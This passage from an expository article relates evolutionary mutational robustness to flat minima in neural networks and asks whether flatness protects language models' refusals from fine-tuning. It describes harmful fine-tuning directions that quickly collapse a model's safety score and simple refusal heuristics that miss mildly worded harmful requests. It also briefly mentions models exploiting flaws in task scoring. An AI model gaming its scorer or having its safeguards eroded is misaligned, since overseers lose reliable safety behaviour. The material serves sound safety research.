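Robustness within the gene affects how long this takes. Suppose the gene gets an average of 0.1 mutations each time it is copied, and nothing selects for it. If 20% of those mutations leave it working, about 14% of lineages still have a working copy after 25 generations. If 60% leave it working, about 37% do. After 100 generations, these shares fall to 0.03% and 2%. The more robust gene lasts about twice as long, but it can't recover its losses because selection doesn't remove the broken copies.

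Mutation-accumulation experiments come close to this situation for a whole organism. Researchers start each generation of a lineage from one individual or a very small group, so selection has little variation to act on and mutations persist largely by chance. Sanjuán and colleagues did this for about 25 generations with 24 lineages from each of their viruses, and both types lost fitness. Their estimates of how often harmful mutations arose and how much each reduced fitness imply that the fragile virus declined about four times as fast as the other.

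In the same experiment, the average harmful mutation reduced the slower virus's fitness by about 6%, compared with 44% for the fragile virus. Harmful mutations weren't significantly rarer in the slower virus, so its robustness came mostly from each one doing less damage. In the simple theory, by contrast, a robust genotype has more mutations with no effect.

Once selection resumes, a virus may regain its fitness without regaining its old sequence. *Molecular Basis for a Lack of Correlation between Viral Fitness* notes that foot-and-mouth disease virus usually recovers from such a loss of fitness through new mutations elsewhere in the genome, with very few true reversals of the original ones.

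Selection for robustness can weaken when several viruses infect the same cell, because a working protein from one can make up for a defective protein in another, so a harmful mutation does less damage. In *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus*, Montville, Froissart and colleagues (2005) predicted that viruses that often share cells would therefore evolve less robustness. They evolved φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, at low and high levels of co-infection, then put both sets of lineages through mutation accumulation. The results supported the prediction. Sanjuán and colleagues count the φ6 work as indirect evidence that robustness can evolve, since it didn't test whether robust viruses outcompete less robust ones at high mutation rates.

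### Robustness and adaptation

Robustness might slow adaptation, because it hides the effects of most mutations and, as Montville and colleagues point out, natural selection can only act on differences that show. Of the two viruses that Sanjuán and colleagues studied, the fragile one gained 54% in fitness during 100 generations in the new environment, while the robust one gained only 7%, which was too little to distinguish from chance. This difference may not be due to robustness, since the fragile virus had never replicated before and so probably had more room to improve.

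The counterargument is that robustness lets a population spread out genetically. If many mutations are harmless, its members can drift far apart while remaining equally fit, and each can produce different mutants. The populations that Forster and colleagues simulated never settled on one sequence. Their most typical sequence changed by one letter every 10 to 30 generations, even while selection was improving their robustness. Some of these differences may prove useful when conditions change. Blundell and colleagues cite simulations of RNA evolution as evidence that robustness helps organisms adapt as well as survive.

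Both arguments can be right over different lengths of time. A robust population has fewer visible differences for selection to act on immediately, but over many generations it can reach a wider range of new traits. Whether it benefits depends on which mutations are nearby, and robustness alone doesn't determine that. An experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski, reported in The New York Times (2011), shows how much nearby mutations can matter. Some lines of *E. coli* took an early lead with helpful mutations but gained little from later ones. Their slower rivals gained much more from later mutations and took over the flask. The experiment concerned helpful mutations, so it doesn't show that the winners tolerated harmful ones any better.

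Adaptation can also reduce robustness. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* found that a plant virus became less tolerant of mutations and environmental changes as it specialised. The same paper describes the origin of robustness as an unsolved problem, because selection can barely act on a mutation whose only effect is to reduce the harm from other mutations. This problem is greatest when mutations are rare, since robustness contributes to fitness at high mutation rates.

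## How flatness is defined and measured in neural networks

Biologists can measure robustness by counting the mutations that leave fitness unchanged. A network's weights are continuous, and almost any change to them alters the loss a little, so researchers have to measure flatness by how much the loss rises. The standard measures extend the parabola of the one-weight graph to billions of weights.

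### How much the loss rises

Suppose a model's weights are at a minimum with loss *L*, and something moves them by *D*, a list with one number per weight. The slopes and curvatures at the starting point give an estimate of the new loss, known as a second-order Taylor expansion:

*L* + *g*ᵀ*D* + ½*D*ᵀ*HD*

Here *g* is the gradient, the list of slopes, and *g*ᵀ*D* is the sum of each slope times the movement of its weight. *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. *Hᵢⱼ* is the rate at which the slope along weight *i* changes as weight *j* moves, and *D*ᵀ*HD* is the sum of *HᵢⱼDᵢDⱼ* over all pairs of weights. At a minimum every slope is zero, so the middle term is zero and the loss rises by about ½*D*ᵀ*HD*. With a single weight, this is the ½*hd*² of the earlier graph. With two weights that don't interact and have curvatures of 200 and 2, moving both by 0.1 raises the loss by 1.01, nearly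 all of it from the first weight.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, rewrite the same expression as half the squared distance the weights move times the curvature along the direction of the move. The damage from fine-tuning therefore depends on how far the weights move and in which direction. The relevant curvature depends on both the model and the particular fine-tuning run, and nobody knows the direction of that run during the original training.

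The estimate is reliable only for small weight changes, and fine-tuning may make larger ones. Watts and colleagues checked this on language models with 60 million weights, which they trained on 12 to 192 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then fine-tuned on computer code. For each run, they put the actual weight change into the formula and compared the predicted loss on the original kind of text with the measured loss. The prediction was usually too high. The gap was small when fine-tuning took small steps, and it grew with larger steps and with more initial training. In these small models, the estimate was therefore a rough upper limit on how much fine-tuning raised the general loss. No theorem guarantees this limit, and the test didn't cover refusals.

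### Noise and the crossover

The formula becomes simpler if the move is random. Let each entry of *D* be an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The product of two different entries is as often negative as positive, so it averages zero, while the square of any one entry averages *s*². Only the terms on the Hessian's diagonal survive, and their sum is the trace, Tr(*H*). The expected loss under noise is therefore about

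*L* + (*s*²/2) · Tr(*H*)

This has the same form as the result for a fitness plateau. The effective growth rate there was *w* · exp(−*U*(1 − *v*)), and its logarithm is ln *w* − *U*(1 − *v*). This is a starting quality, ln *w*, minus a penalty equal to the amount of disturbance, *U*, times the fragility, 1 − *v*.

| | Evolution | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Quality when undisturbed | ln *w* | −*L* |
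| Amount of disturbance | *U* | *s*²/2 |
| Fragility | 1 − *v* | Tr(*H*) |
| Quality when disturbed | ln *w* − *U*(1 − *v*) | −*L* − (*s*²/2) · Tr(*H*) |
| Crossover | *U*\* = ln(*w*₁/*w*₂) / (*v*₂ − *v*₁) | *s*\*² = 2(*L*₂ − *L*₁) / (Tr *H*₁ − Tr *H*₂) |

A sharp minimum might have a loss of 1.00 and a trace of 3,000, and a flat one a loss of 1.05 and a trace of 1,000. Then *s*\*² is 0.1/2,000, or 0.00005, and *s*\* is about 0.007. With noise of 0.005 per weight, the sharp minimum has the lower expected loss, 1.04 against 1.06. With noise of 0.01, the flat one does, 1.10 against 1.15. As in the evolutionary case, there would be no crossover if the deeper minimum were also the flatter one.

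For a language model, −*L* matches ln *w* quite literally. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gives to the correct next word, so exp(−*L*) is a typical probability for that word. Losses of 1.00 and 1.05 correspond to probabilities of 0.368 and 0.350, so the sharper model, which has the lower loss, is about 5% better when undisturbed, like a genotype that copies itself 5% faster.

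Both formulas measure quality after a disturbance. In evolution that quality is a growth rate, so the population with the larger value takes over, whereas in a network the value only ranks two minima by how well they perform under noise.

The algebra also matches only the two-region model, where each mutation is either harmless or lethal. In the smooth landscape that Pathiraja and Wacker solved, mutations build up over generations until selection balances them, and the resulting evolutionary penalty is proportional to mutation size divided by peak width. The penalty from a single dose of noise is proportional to the square of that ratio. Making a peak ten times wider therefore divides the evolutionary penalty by ten and the noise penalty by a hundred.

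### Average-case and worst-case flatness

The trace measures the average effect of noise, but two minima with the same trace can have very different curvature in their sharpest directions. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature along it, and the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define average-case sharpness as the expected rise in loss under random weight changes, and worst-case sharpness as the largest rise that any change within a given distance can cause. For small changes around a minimum, average-case sharpness depends on the trace and worst-case sharpness on the largest eigenvalue.

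Consider two minima of a model with a million weights. One has a curvature of 100 in 100 directions and none in the other 999,900, while the other has a curvature of 0.01 in every direction. Both traces are 10,000. A random step of length 1 has about a millionth of its squared length in each direction, so it raises the loss by about ½ × 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.005, at either minimum. A step of length 1 within the 100 steep directions raises the loss by 50 at the first minimum, but no step of that length raises it by more than 0.005 at the second. The quadratic approximation would probably become inaccurate well before a rise of 50, but even a step a tenth as long would raise the loss by 0.5 at the first minimum.

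Testing with random noise won't reveal the difference. At the first minimum, the worst step raises the loss 10,000 times as much as the average step, but the chance that a random step raises it even twice as much as the average is below one in ten million.

Average-case flatness does give some protection against deliberately chosen steps, although very little in a large model. Chen and colleagues apply a theorem from randomised smoothing, a technique for certifying that small changes to an input can't alter a classifier's answer. Suppose a model scores *p* on average on a safety test when its weights carry Gaussian noise of scale *σ*. After any further change to the weights of total length *r*, in any direction, the noisy model still scores at least

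Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*)

on average, where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use a noise scale of 0.003 and a score of 0.9. With those values, the guaranteed score falls to one half when *r* is about 0.004. The noise itself, spread over some seven billion weights, has a total length of about 250. If fine-tuning changed every weight by just one ten-millionth, *r* would be about 0.008 and the guaranteed score about 7%.

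The real score after such a change could be far higher, since this is only a lower bound, which Chen and colleagues describe as loose. The bound becomes stronger in proportion to the noise a model can tolerate. But the gap between 0.004 and 250 shows how little a model's tolerance of random noise can guarantee about a deliberately chosen change.

### Measuring curvature in a large model

The Hessian of a model with eight billion weights has 64 quintillion entries, so researchers never write it out. They use Hessian–vector products, which multiply *H* by a chosen list of numbers without building *H*. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* notes that the computation needed for each product grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

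The two standard procedures appear in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026). The first finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by *H* and rescaling it. The part along the direction of greatest curvature grows fastest and eventually dominates, for the same reason that one mixture of genotypes comes to dominate a quasispecies. The second estimates the trace by averaging *z*ᵀ*Hz* over several random vectors *z* whose entries are each +1 or −1. The off-diagonal terms average to zero, as they did for Gaussian noise, so the mean approaches the trace. Dividing the trace estimate by the number of weights gives the mean curvature per weight.

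*Entropic Confinement* (2025) also estimates the trace from gradients alone, which takes less compute. Near a minimum, the average squared gradient of the log-probability can approximate curvature, provided the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies of outcomes.

The largest eigenvalue takes more computation to measure because the procedure needs many products in sequence. According to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), most studies of it have been limited to networks with up to around 10 million weights, about 800 times fewer than Llama-3.1-8B has. The paper proposes a substitute measure that requires less computation and can be used on large language models, based on the link between curvature and unstable training. Such substitutes are not yet common, so most direct evidence about worst-case flatness comes from networks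 much smaller than the chat models people use.

### The rescaling objection

A more basic difficulty is that two networks can behave identically but have very different curvatures. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues made this point in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) about networks of rectified linear units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of these units by ten and dividing all the weights coming out by ten leaves the network's output the same for every input.

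A model with two weights shows how rescaling affects curvature. Let the output be the product *ab*, the target be 1, and the loss be ½(*ab* − 1)². At a minimum, the trace of the Hessian is *a*² + *b*². It is 2 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, but 100.01 when *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, although both settings compute the same output. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. Another definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant, makes all minima equally flat, because each has an endless range of equivalent settings and therefore infinite volume.

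Newer designs still have this problem. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) studies the scale vectors in language models, which are small sets of learned multipliers. In its simplified model of a weight times its multiplier, the curvature again depends on how the product is split between the two.

This is a serious objection to using raw curvature to predict generalisation, meaning performance on new data, because the two copies give the same answers on any data. It matters less when curvature is used to predict the effect of weight noise, because the copies differ in how well they withstand it. In the example, adding noise of 0.1 to each weight raises the expected loss by about 0.01 at the first setting and about 0.5 at the second. The copy with the higher trace is therefore the more fragile one.

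In quantisation formats where a group of weights shares a scale, by contrast, making every weight in the group ten times larger also makes the gaps between permitted values ten times wider. Rounding errors therefore grow in proportion to the weights and affect the output as much as before. Such rounding would harm the two copies equally, but anyone relying on the raw trace would wrongly expect it to harm one far more.

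Adaptive sharpness corrects for scale by making the noise on each weight proportional to the weight's size. In the average case, the measure is then proportional to the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, each multiplied by the square of its weight. For the two settings above, this sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 and 0.01 × 100 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the correction also handles the main rescalings in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, though it handles one of them only approximately.

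Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use a related measure, relative sharpness, which multiplies the trace for one layer by the squared size of that layer's weights. Even with this correction for scale, a confident network looks much flatter than a less confident one. In their formula for a classifier's final layer, the trace for each example includes the sum of *y*(1 − *y*) over the possible answers, where *y* is the probability that the network gives to each. With two answers at 0.6 and 0.4 the sum is 0.48, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. The trace doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a network that is confidently wrong looks just as flat as one that is confidently right.

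### What flatness predicts

Walter and colleagues measured sharpness in image classifiers while altering pictures step by step to cause mistakes. In flatter networks, the loss stayed low for more steps, then rose suddenly. Under a stronger attack, sharpness peaked where the network's answer changed, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong answer. They conclude that flatness protects a network only near the point where it is measured. They changed inputs rather than weights, but they show that changing an input can be equivalent to changing the final layer's weights. Their claim that the final layer determines curvature throughout the network doesn't extend to transformers.

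Chen and colleagues accept the result but think it is less of a threat to fine-tuning. They argue that an attacker can search far across the landscape, whereas fine-tuning a large model moves its weights only slightly, so local protection may be enough. This depends on fine-tuning also moving the weights in a harmless direction, because their own worst-case search found damage very close to the starting point. They also see confidence as useful, since confidence in correct behaviour creates the basin they want to preserve. But flatness can preserve harmful behaviour too, since a model that confidently complied with harmful requests could be just as flat as one that refused them.

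Much of the older interest in flat minima came from the hope that they generalise better. In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues found little support for this in networks that were modern at the time, even when they used adaptive sharpness. Among 56 image models with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative, and in some comparisons the flattest models made the most mistakes. Across 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. Sharpness mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), and these settings helped generalisation in some cases and hurt it in others. In a very simple network, average-case and worst-case sharpness could rank solutions in opposite orders.

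*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports a compatible result on artificial tasks, where both sharp and flat models could generalise perfectly. These results do not refute the idea that flatness protects a model's behaviour. Generalisation is about how the same weights perform on new data, while robustness to noise, rounding or fine-tuning is about how changed weights perform on the same data. A flatness measure can fail to predict generalisation and still predict robustness, because its mathematical connection to robustness is much more direct.

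There is some evidence that flatness helps predict the outcome of fine-tuning. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted accuracy after fine-tuning from features of the dataset and of a trial run of 100 training steps. From more than 50 candidate features it kept 24, including an estimate of flatness made by perturbing the weights. The prediction combined all 24, so its accuracy can't be credited to flatness. It also can't be carried over to refusals, because the accuracy being predicted was mainly on a test of general knowledge.

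### Which loss is flat?

Every measure so far requires choosing a loss, and a chat model has several that bear on safety. For refusals there are at least four candidates: the pretraining loss on general text, the loss on refusals, the loss on harmful answers, and a pass/fail score for behaviour. Researchers faced the same choice earlier with image classifiers. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) warns that flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to track robustness to deliberately altered images, and measures flatness on the loss for altered images instead.

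A hypothetical model can reply to a harmful request only with a fixed refusal or a fixed harmful answer. A small change to its weights lowers the probability of refusal from 99.9% to 99% and affects nothing else. Such refusals account for one in 100,000 of the predictions used to compute the general loss.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General loss | – | Up by less than 0.0000001 |
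| Loss on the refusal | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Loss on the harmful answer | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Behaviour if the model always gives its likelier reply | Refuses | Refuses |
| Behaviour if the model picks replies at random by probability | Complies 1 time in 1,000 | Complies 1 time in 100 |

The harmful answer has become ten times more likely, but the model has barely changed by the first two measures and hasn't changed at all by the fourth.

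The general loss can hide a large failure because its Hessian is an average that weights each kind of text by its share of the data. Suppose refusals make up 1 in 100,000 of the texts, and the refusal loss has a curvature of 1,000 in a direction where the loss on everything else is flat. The general loss then has a curvature of 0.01 in that direction, and a step of 0.1 along it would raise the refusal loss by 5 but the general loss by only 0.00005.

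Measuring a safety loss directly avoids this averaging. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) examine losses that are low when a model favours the safer of two replies in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They ranked neurons by how closely each matched a signal that separates safe from unsafe replies, then perturbed the weights to raise the loss as much as possible. Fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise, and the same number of randomly chosen neurons contributed much less. This resembles the minimum with a million weights and 100 steep directions, where random noise mostly misses the steep directions.

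Yang and colleagues also estimate how far the weights in this sensitive group can move before behaviour becomes unsafe. If the loss is *L*, the highest tolerable loss is *τ* and the largest eigenvalue within the group is *λ*, the limit is roughly

√(2(*τ* − *L*)/*λ*)

For a loss of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.7, the distance the weights can move before the loss reaches the threshold is 0.1 when *λ* is 100 and 0.01 when *λ* is 10,000. The formula leaves out the slope of the safety loss, so it assumes that training has reached a minimum of that loss.

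For harmful answers, the slope of the loss matters more than its curvature. Safety training makes these answers unlikely, which raises their loss, so a safe model isn't at a minimum of that loss. If the slope and curvature in some direction are both 10, a step of 0.01 changes the loss by 0.1 through the slope and by only 0.0005 through the curvature. Fine-tuning on harmful answers always moves down this slope, but a test that adds random noise would miss it. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues' analysis, the slope away from a minimum dominates the worst-case change in loss but cancels out of the average, because random steps go uphill as often as downhill.

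A pass/fail score needs a different definition of flatness. It changes only when a reply flips from safe to unsafe, so its slope and curvature are zero almost everywhere and the Hessian is useless. Chen and colleagues instead define a model as having a basin of size *σ* if Gaussian noise of that scale lowers its average score by no more than a chosen tolerance. This measures what users would notice, but it can't detect a refusal that is close to flipping. They acknowledge that the model's confidence may change inside a basin while the score stays level. But they argue that pass/fail marking doesn't fully explain the level score, because the model often rewords its answers inside the basin and still gets them right.

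They also found a direction in weight space along which Qwen2.5-7B's safety score collapsed quickly, while its scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed nearly flat. They obtained this direction by fine-tuning the model for ten steps on harmful examples and taking the resulting change in the weights, then plotted the scores at increasing distances along it.

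## Does training select for flat minima?

An ordinary training run has one set of weights and no mutants, so it lacks the pressure that moves a quasispecies onto flat regions of the fitness landscape. Gradient descent that uses all the data and takes small steps goes downhill until the slope is zero, which can happen at a sharp minimum as easily as at a flat one. Any preference for flatness has to come from something else, and the candidates are the size of the steps, the randomness of small batches, the amount of data, and training methods that score perturbed copies of the model.

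### Large steps

In the one-weight picture, the slope at a distance *d* from the minimum is *hd*. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by the learning rate *η* and moves the weight back by that amount, so the new distance is

(1 − *ηh*) · *d*

Suppose the curvature *h* is 200. With a learning rate *η* of 0.001, each step brings the weight 20% closer to the minimum. With 0.009, the weight overshoots the minimum but still ends up 20% closer. With 0.011, it lands 20% further away, and the distance grows with each step until the weight leaves the valley. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2/*η*.

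This rules out the sharpest minima but doesn't rank the others, and training often ends close to the limit. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) describe how sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches the "edge of stability", where training is only just stable. They call it a paradox that this pattern coexists with the older belief that training seeks flat minima, but they mean only that nobody fully understands it.

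The limit also applies only to the direction with the greatest curvature. With a learning rate of 0.01, no direction can have a curvature above 200, but the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, could still reach 1.6 trillion in a model with eight billion weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and a cut from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit from 200 to 2,000. Most language models are trained with optimisers that adjust the step for each weight separately, so their exact limits differ from these figures.

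### Small batches

At every step of stochastic gradient descent, the random choice of examples adds noise to the change in the weights. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) explains why this noise might favour wide minima. The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, so batches of 32 examples produce about 32 times as much variance as batches of 1,024. Near a minimum, the strength of the noise in each direction is also proportional to the curvature in that direction, provided that the loss is a negative log probability and the model's probabilities are accurate. Unlike mutation, the noise is therefore stronger in a narrow valley than in a wide one, so the weights escape from narrow valleys more easily.

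Xu and colleagues tested this idea in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their network is a stack of layers that only multiply and add, and it learns to imitate a fixed rule from examples whose correct answers, or labels, contain noise. It has endlessly many minima with the same loss, some of them arbitrarily sharp, because of the same rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described. Which of them training chooses depends on a second quantity. Earlier work had shown that stochastic gradient descent with small steps behaves roughly as if it were minimising

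loss + (*η*/4) · (average squared length of the batch gradient)

Among equally deep minima the first term is a tie, so the second decides. Xu and colleagues call it the gradient fluctuation, and it isn't the same as sharpness. If *Jₖ* is the squared sensitivity of output *k* to the weights, and *vₖ* is the variance of the noise in that output's labels, then for a well-trained network with two outputs:

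- sharpness is about *J*₁ + *J*₂
- fluctuation is about *v*₁*J*₁ + *v*₂*J*₂, apart from a factor for batch size

Two hypothetical minima show how the rankings can differ.

| | *J*₁ | *J*₂ | Sharpness | Fluctuation if both variances are 1 | Fluctuation if the variances are 1 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5.05 |
| Minimum B | 1 | 25 | 26 | 26 | 1.25 |

Training favors the flatter minimum, A, when all outputs are equally noisy. When the noise is unequal, it favors B, which is 2.6 times as sharp, because B's high sensitivity is in an output with almost no noise and so adds little to the fluctuation.

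In the exact solution, too, training reaches the flattest minimum only if the noise is the same across all outputs, and otherwise it reaches a sharper one. By the formula, a very deep network with two equally important outputs reaches a minimum about 3 times as sharp as the flattest one if the standard deviation of one output's noise is 10 times the other's. If it is 100 times the other's, the minimum is about 25 times as sharp, and the sharpness keeps growing without limit as the noise becomes more unequal.

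Xu and colleagues then trained ordinary networks, including transformers, and found that these also became sharper as the noise became more uneven. When they switched a linear network from small batches to the full dataset partway through, it stopped getting sharper, which is good evidence that the small batches were the cause. Watching sharpness during a run can still mislead, because in their solution the final value doesn't depend on the starting point. The same training makes a network sharper if it starts out flatter than that value and flatter if it starts out sharper.

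Noise in language is very uneven. A word such as "the" is often easy to predict, while nouns and verbs are much harder, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why transformers get sharper. But their exact solution uses squared error, which treats every output as equally noisy even when the noise is uneven. Language models normally train on log probabilities, for which Zhang and colleagues found that noise and curvature match if the model's probabilities are accurate. In that case, low fluctuation and a low trace are equivalent. This reconciles the two theories in principle, but Xu and colleagues also saw sharpening in experiments with a log-probability loss, so the match may not hold in practice.

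Xu and colleagues' theory describes where training ends up, not how it gets there, and it applies only to small learning rates. They say that very large learning rates might suppress the preference for sharpness, and that their approach can't explain the edge of stability.

A further difficulty for safety training is that the pressure toward flat minima comes from errors on the training examples. Once a model fits its example refusals almost perfectly, each refusal's gradient is close to zero, so there is hardly any gradient fluctuation left to reduce. Mutation, by contrast, continues at the same rate in a perfectly adapted population.

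### The amount of data

Bayesian statistics offers a different reason to expect flat minima. It gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on how well that setting fits the data. A broad, flat region contains more good settings than a narrow one, so its total probability can be higher even if its best setting fits slightly worse.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain the trade-off using singular learning theory, a mathematical framework that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. For *n* training examples, each region has a free energy of about

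*nL* + *k* · ln *n*

and the region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. *L* is the loss at the region's minimum. The number *k*, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity and is lower for broader basins. A simple solution with a higher loss beats a complex, accurate one as long as

*n* / ln *n* < (difference in *k*) / (difference in *L*)

Suppose the simple solution has a loss of 1.05 and *k* = 100, and the accurate one has a loss of 1.00 and *k* = 200. The ratio on the right is then 2,000, and the preference switches from the simple solution to the accurate one at about 19,800 examples.

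| Examples | Simple solution's penalty for accuracy | Accurate solution's penalty for complexity | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 691 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 500 | 921 | Simple |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 990 | Accurate |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,382 | Accurate |

The accuracy penalty grows in proportion to the amount of data, but the complexity penalty grows only with the logarithm of that amount. So the preference for broad basins fades as data accumulates, whereas in evolution it lasts as long as mutation continues.

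Curvature becomes unimportant even sooner. In an ordinary parabola-shaped valley, *k* is half the number of weights, however wide the valley is. Extra width lowers the free energy only by a fixed amount, which is half the difference between the logarithms of the two curvatures. For the valleys with curvatures of 200 and 2, this is about 2.3. If the narrow valley had a loss 0.05 lower, it would become the more probable of the two after only 46 examples.

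Because the free energy depends on the logarithm of the curvature, this preference also does little to rule out a few very steep directions. Raising the curvature in one direction from 1 to a million adds almost a million to the trace but only 6.9 to the free energy. A region can therefore have high posterior probability and still contain directions in which a small step sharply raises the loss.

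How much this matters depends on the stage of training. Zhang and colleagues derived a similar free energy in which the deciding factor is the number of examples per weight. They found that wide, shallow minima can be best when examples are scarce, as in image recognition, where they estimated about one example for every ten weights. Language models usually have far more data per weight in pretraining. The small models that Watts and colleagues trained saw between 200 and 3,200 tokens per weight. Safety training and other fine-tuning use much smaller datasets, so the preference for simple solutions should be stronger there.

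A preference for simpler solutions may not be good for safety. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the simple solution as misaligned and the complex one as intended. Human values contain many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that gives the right answer on most training examples can be much simpler than the behaviour the developers wanted. For example, a model might learn to refuse any request that contains an alarming word. Such a rule could survive a lot of noise in the weights and still allow a harmful request phrased in mild language. Even if the training data specify the right behaviour perfectly, the simpler rule can be more probable until there is enough data.

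Gradient descent doesn't sample from the Bayesian distribution, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, so the theory may not describe real training. Their main evidence that the theory does apply is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution with low estimated complexity, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems. The theory predicts this order if further training has the same effect as more data. In this case, training moved away from the simpler, flatter solution even though it was the better one.

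### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies resemble mutation and selection more closely than any other common way to train a network. At each step, the method makes copies (the offspring) of the current model (the parent), adds different Gaussian noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies on the task. It then averages the noise patterns, counting those from above-average copies as positive and the rest as negative, and moves the parent's weights a short way in the resulting direction.

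In expectation, this raises the average score of the noisy copies instead of the parent's own score. If *R* is the parent's score, *σ* is the scale of the noise and *Q* describes how sharply the score falls away around the parent, the average is about

*R* − (*σ*²/2) · Tr(*Q*)

The second term is the same noise penalty as before, but here it is part of the training objective, so the method does favor flat regions.

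The two-weight model from the rescaling example shows how strong that preference is. Its output is *ab*, its target is 1, and the trace at a minimum is *a*² + *b*². Ordinary gradient descent stops at *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, because the loss there is already zero. Noise of size *σ* adds ½*σ*²(*a*² + *b*²) to the average loss. This term slopes down along the valley towards the flatter setting, *a* = *b* = 1. Its slope is proportional to *σ*², so at *a* = 10 it is 0.1 if *σ* is 0.1, but only 0.00001 if *σ* is 0.001.

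Lehman and colleagues found in 2018 that the pull could have a measurable effect. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lehman's team trained a network of nearly 167,000 weights both with evolution strategies and with a method that estimates the slope for a single model. The network trained with evolution strategies withstood changes to its weights better.

Qiu and colleagues later applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of weights, using 30 offspring per step, where earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires reaching a target number by arithmetic, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best reinforcement learning run. Qiu and colleagues also report that their models were less likely to exploit flaws in the scoring, which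 they attribute to optimising a distribution of models instead of a single one.

### When every offspring is worse

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained in this way became less tolerant of noise, the opposite of what one might expect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown for 500 steps, with 30 offspring per step and a noise scale of 0.001. At the start, many offspring scored higher than their parent. Partway through, almost none did, yet the parent kept improving.

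To find out why, they perturbed saved copies of the model from different stages of training, 300 times each at several noise scales. Noise hardly changed the original model's average score, but it consistently lowered the score after 100 steps of training and lowered it more after 500. By then, copies perturbed at the noise scale used in training scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model on Sudoku. Noise did more harm to the new skill as training went on, even though the method's objective penalizes this.

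This doesn't refute the result from 2018. A model that hasn't learned a skill has little performance to lose, so some of the original model's apparent flatness may just reflect poor performance. Dailey and colleagues also didn't compare their models with equally skilled ones trained by gradient descent, which might be even more fragile. But the experiment does show that penalizing sharpness in the objective doesn't guarantee a flatter final model.

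The parent can improve because training uses only the differences between offspring. Suppose the parent scores 80 and two offspring score 71 and 69. Both are worse than the parent, but the method subtracts their average score and moves the parent towards the first and away from the second.

Those differences mostly reflect the slope, because random steps in a large model all have nearly the same length. For seven billion weights, the lengths typically vary by less than one part in 100,000. If the curvature were the same in every direction, each offspring would therefore lose almost the same amount to it, and subtracting the average would remove that loss. The slope's effect would remain, because some steps go uphill and others downhill.

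The cancellation works even when the curvature is uneven, as long as it is spread over many directions. With *r* equally steep directions and no curvature elsewhere, the average loss is √(*r*/2) times the spread that the curvature causes. If *r* is 20,000, the average loss is 100 times the spread, so a drop of 10 points would vary by only about 0.1 between offspring.

Dailey and colleagues checked that the rankings were informative by testing the same directions at several distances. Directions that did relatively well at a large distance also tended to do well close to the parent, where some of them beat the parent. Training with smaller noise produced more offspring that were better than the parent, but led to much less progress. A tiny change in the weights can flip a few answers roughly at random, and at short distances these flips hide the effect of the slope.

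Averaging is also necessary. When Dailey and colleagues moved the parent only in the direction of the best offspring, with the step scaled down to its normal length, the parent improved more slowly. Averaging 30 noise patterns keeps the uphill part they share and cancels much of the rest. At the study's settings, the parent's step is about one-eleventh as long as an offspring's, so it loses only about 1/120 as much to curvature.

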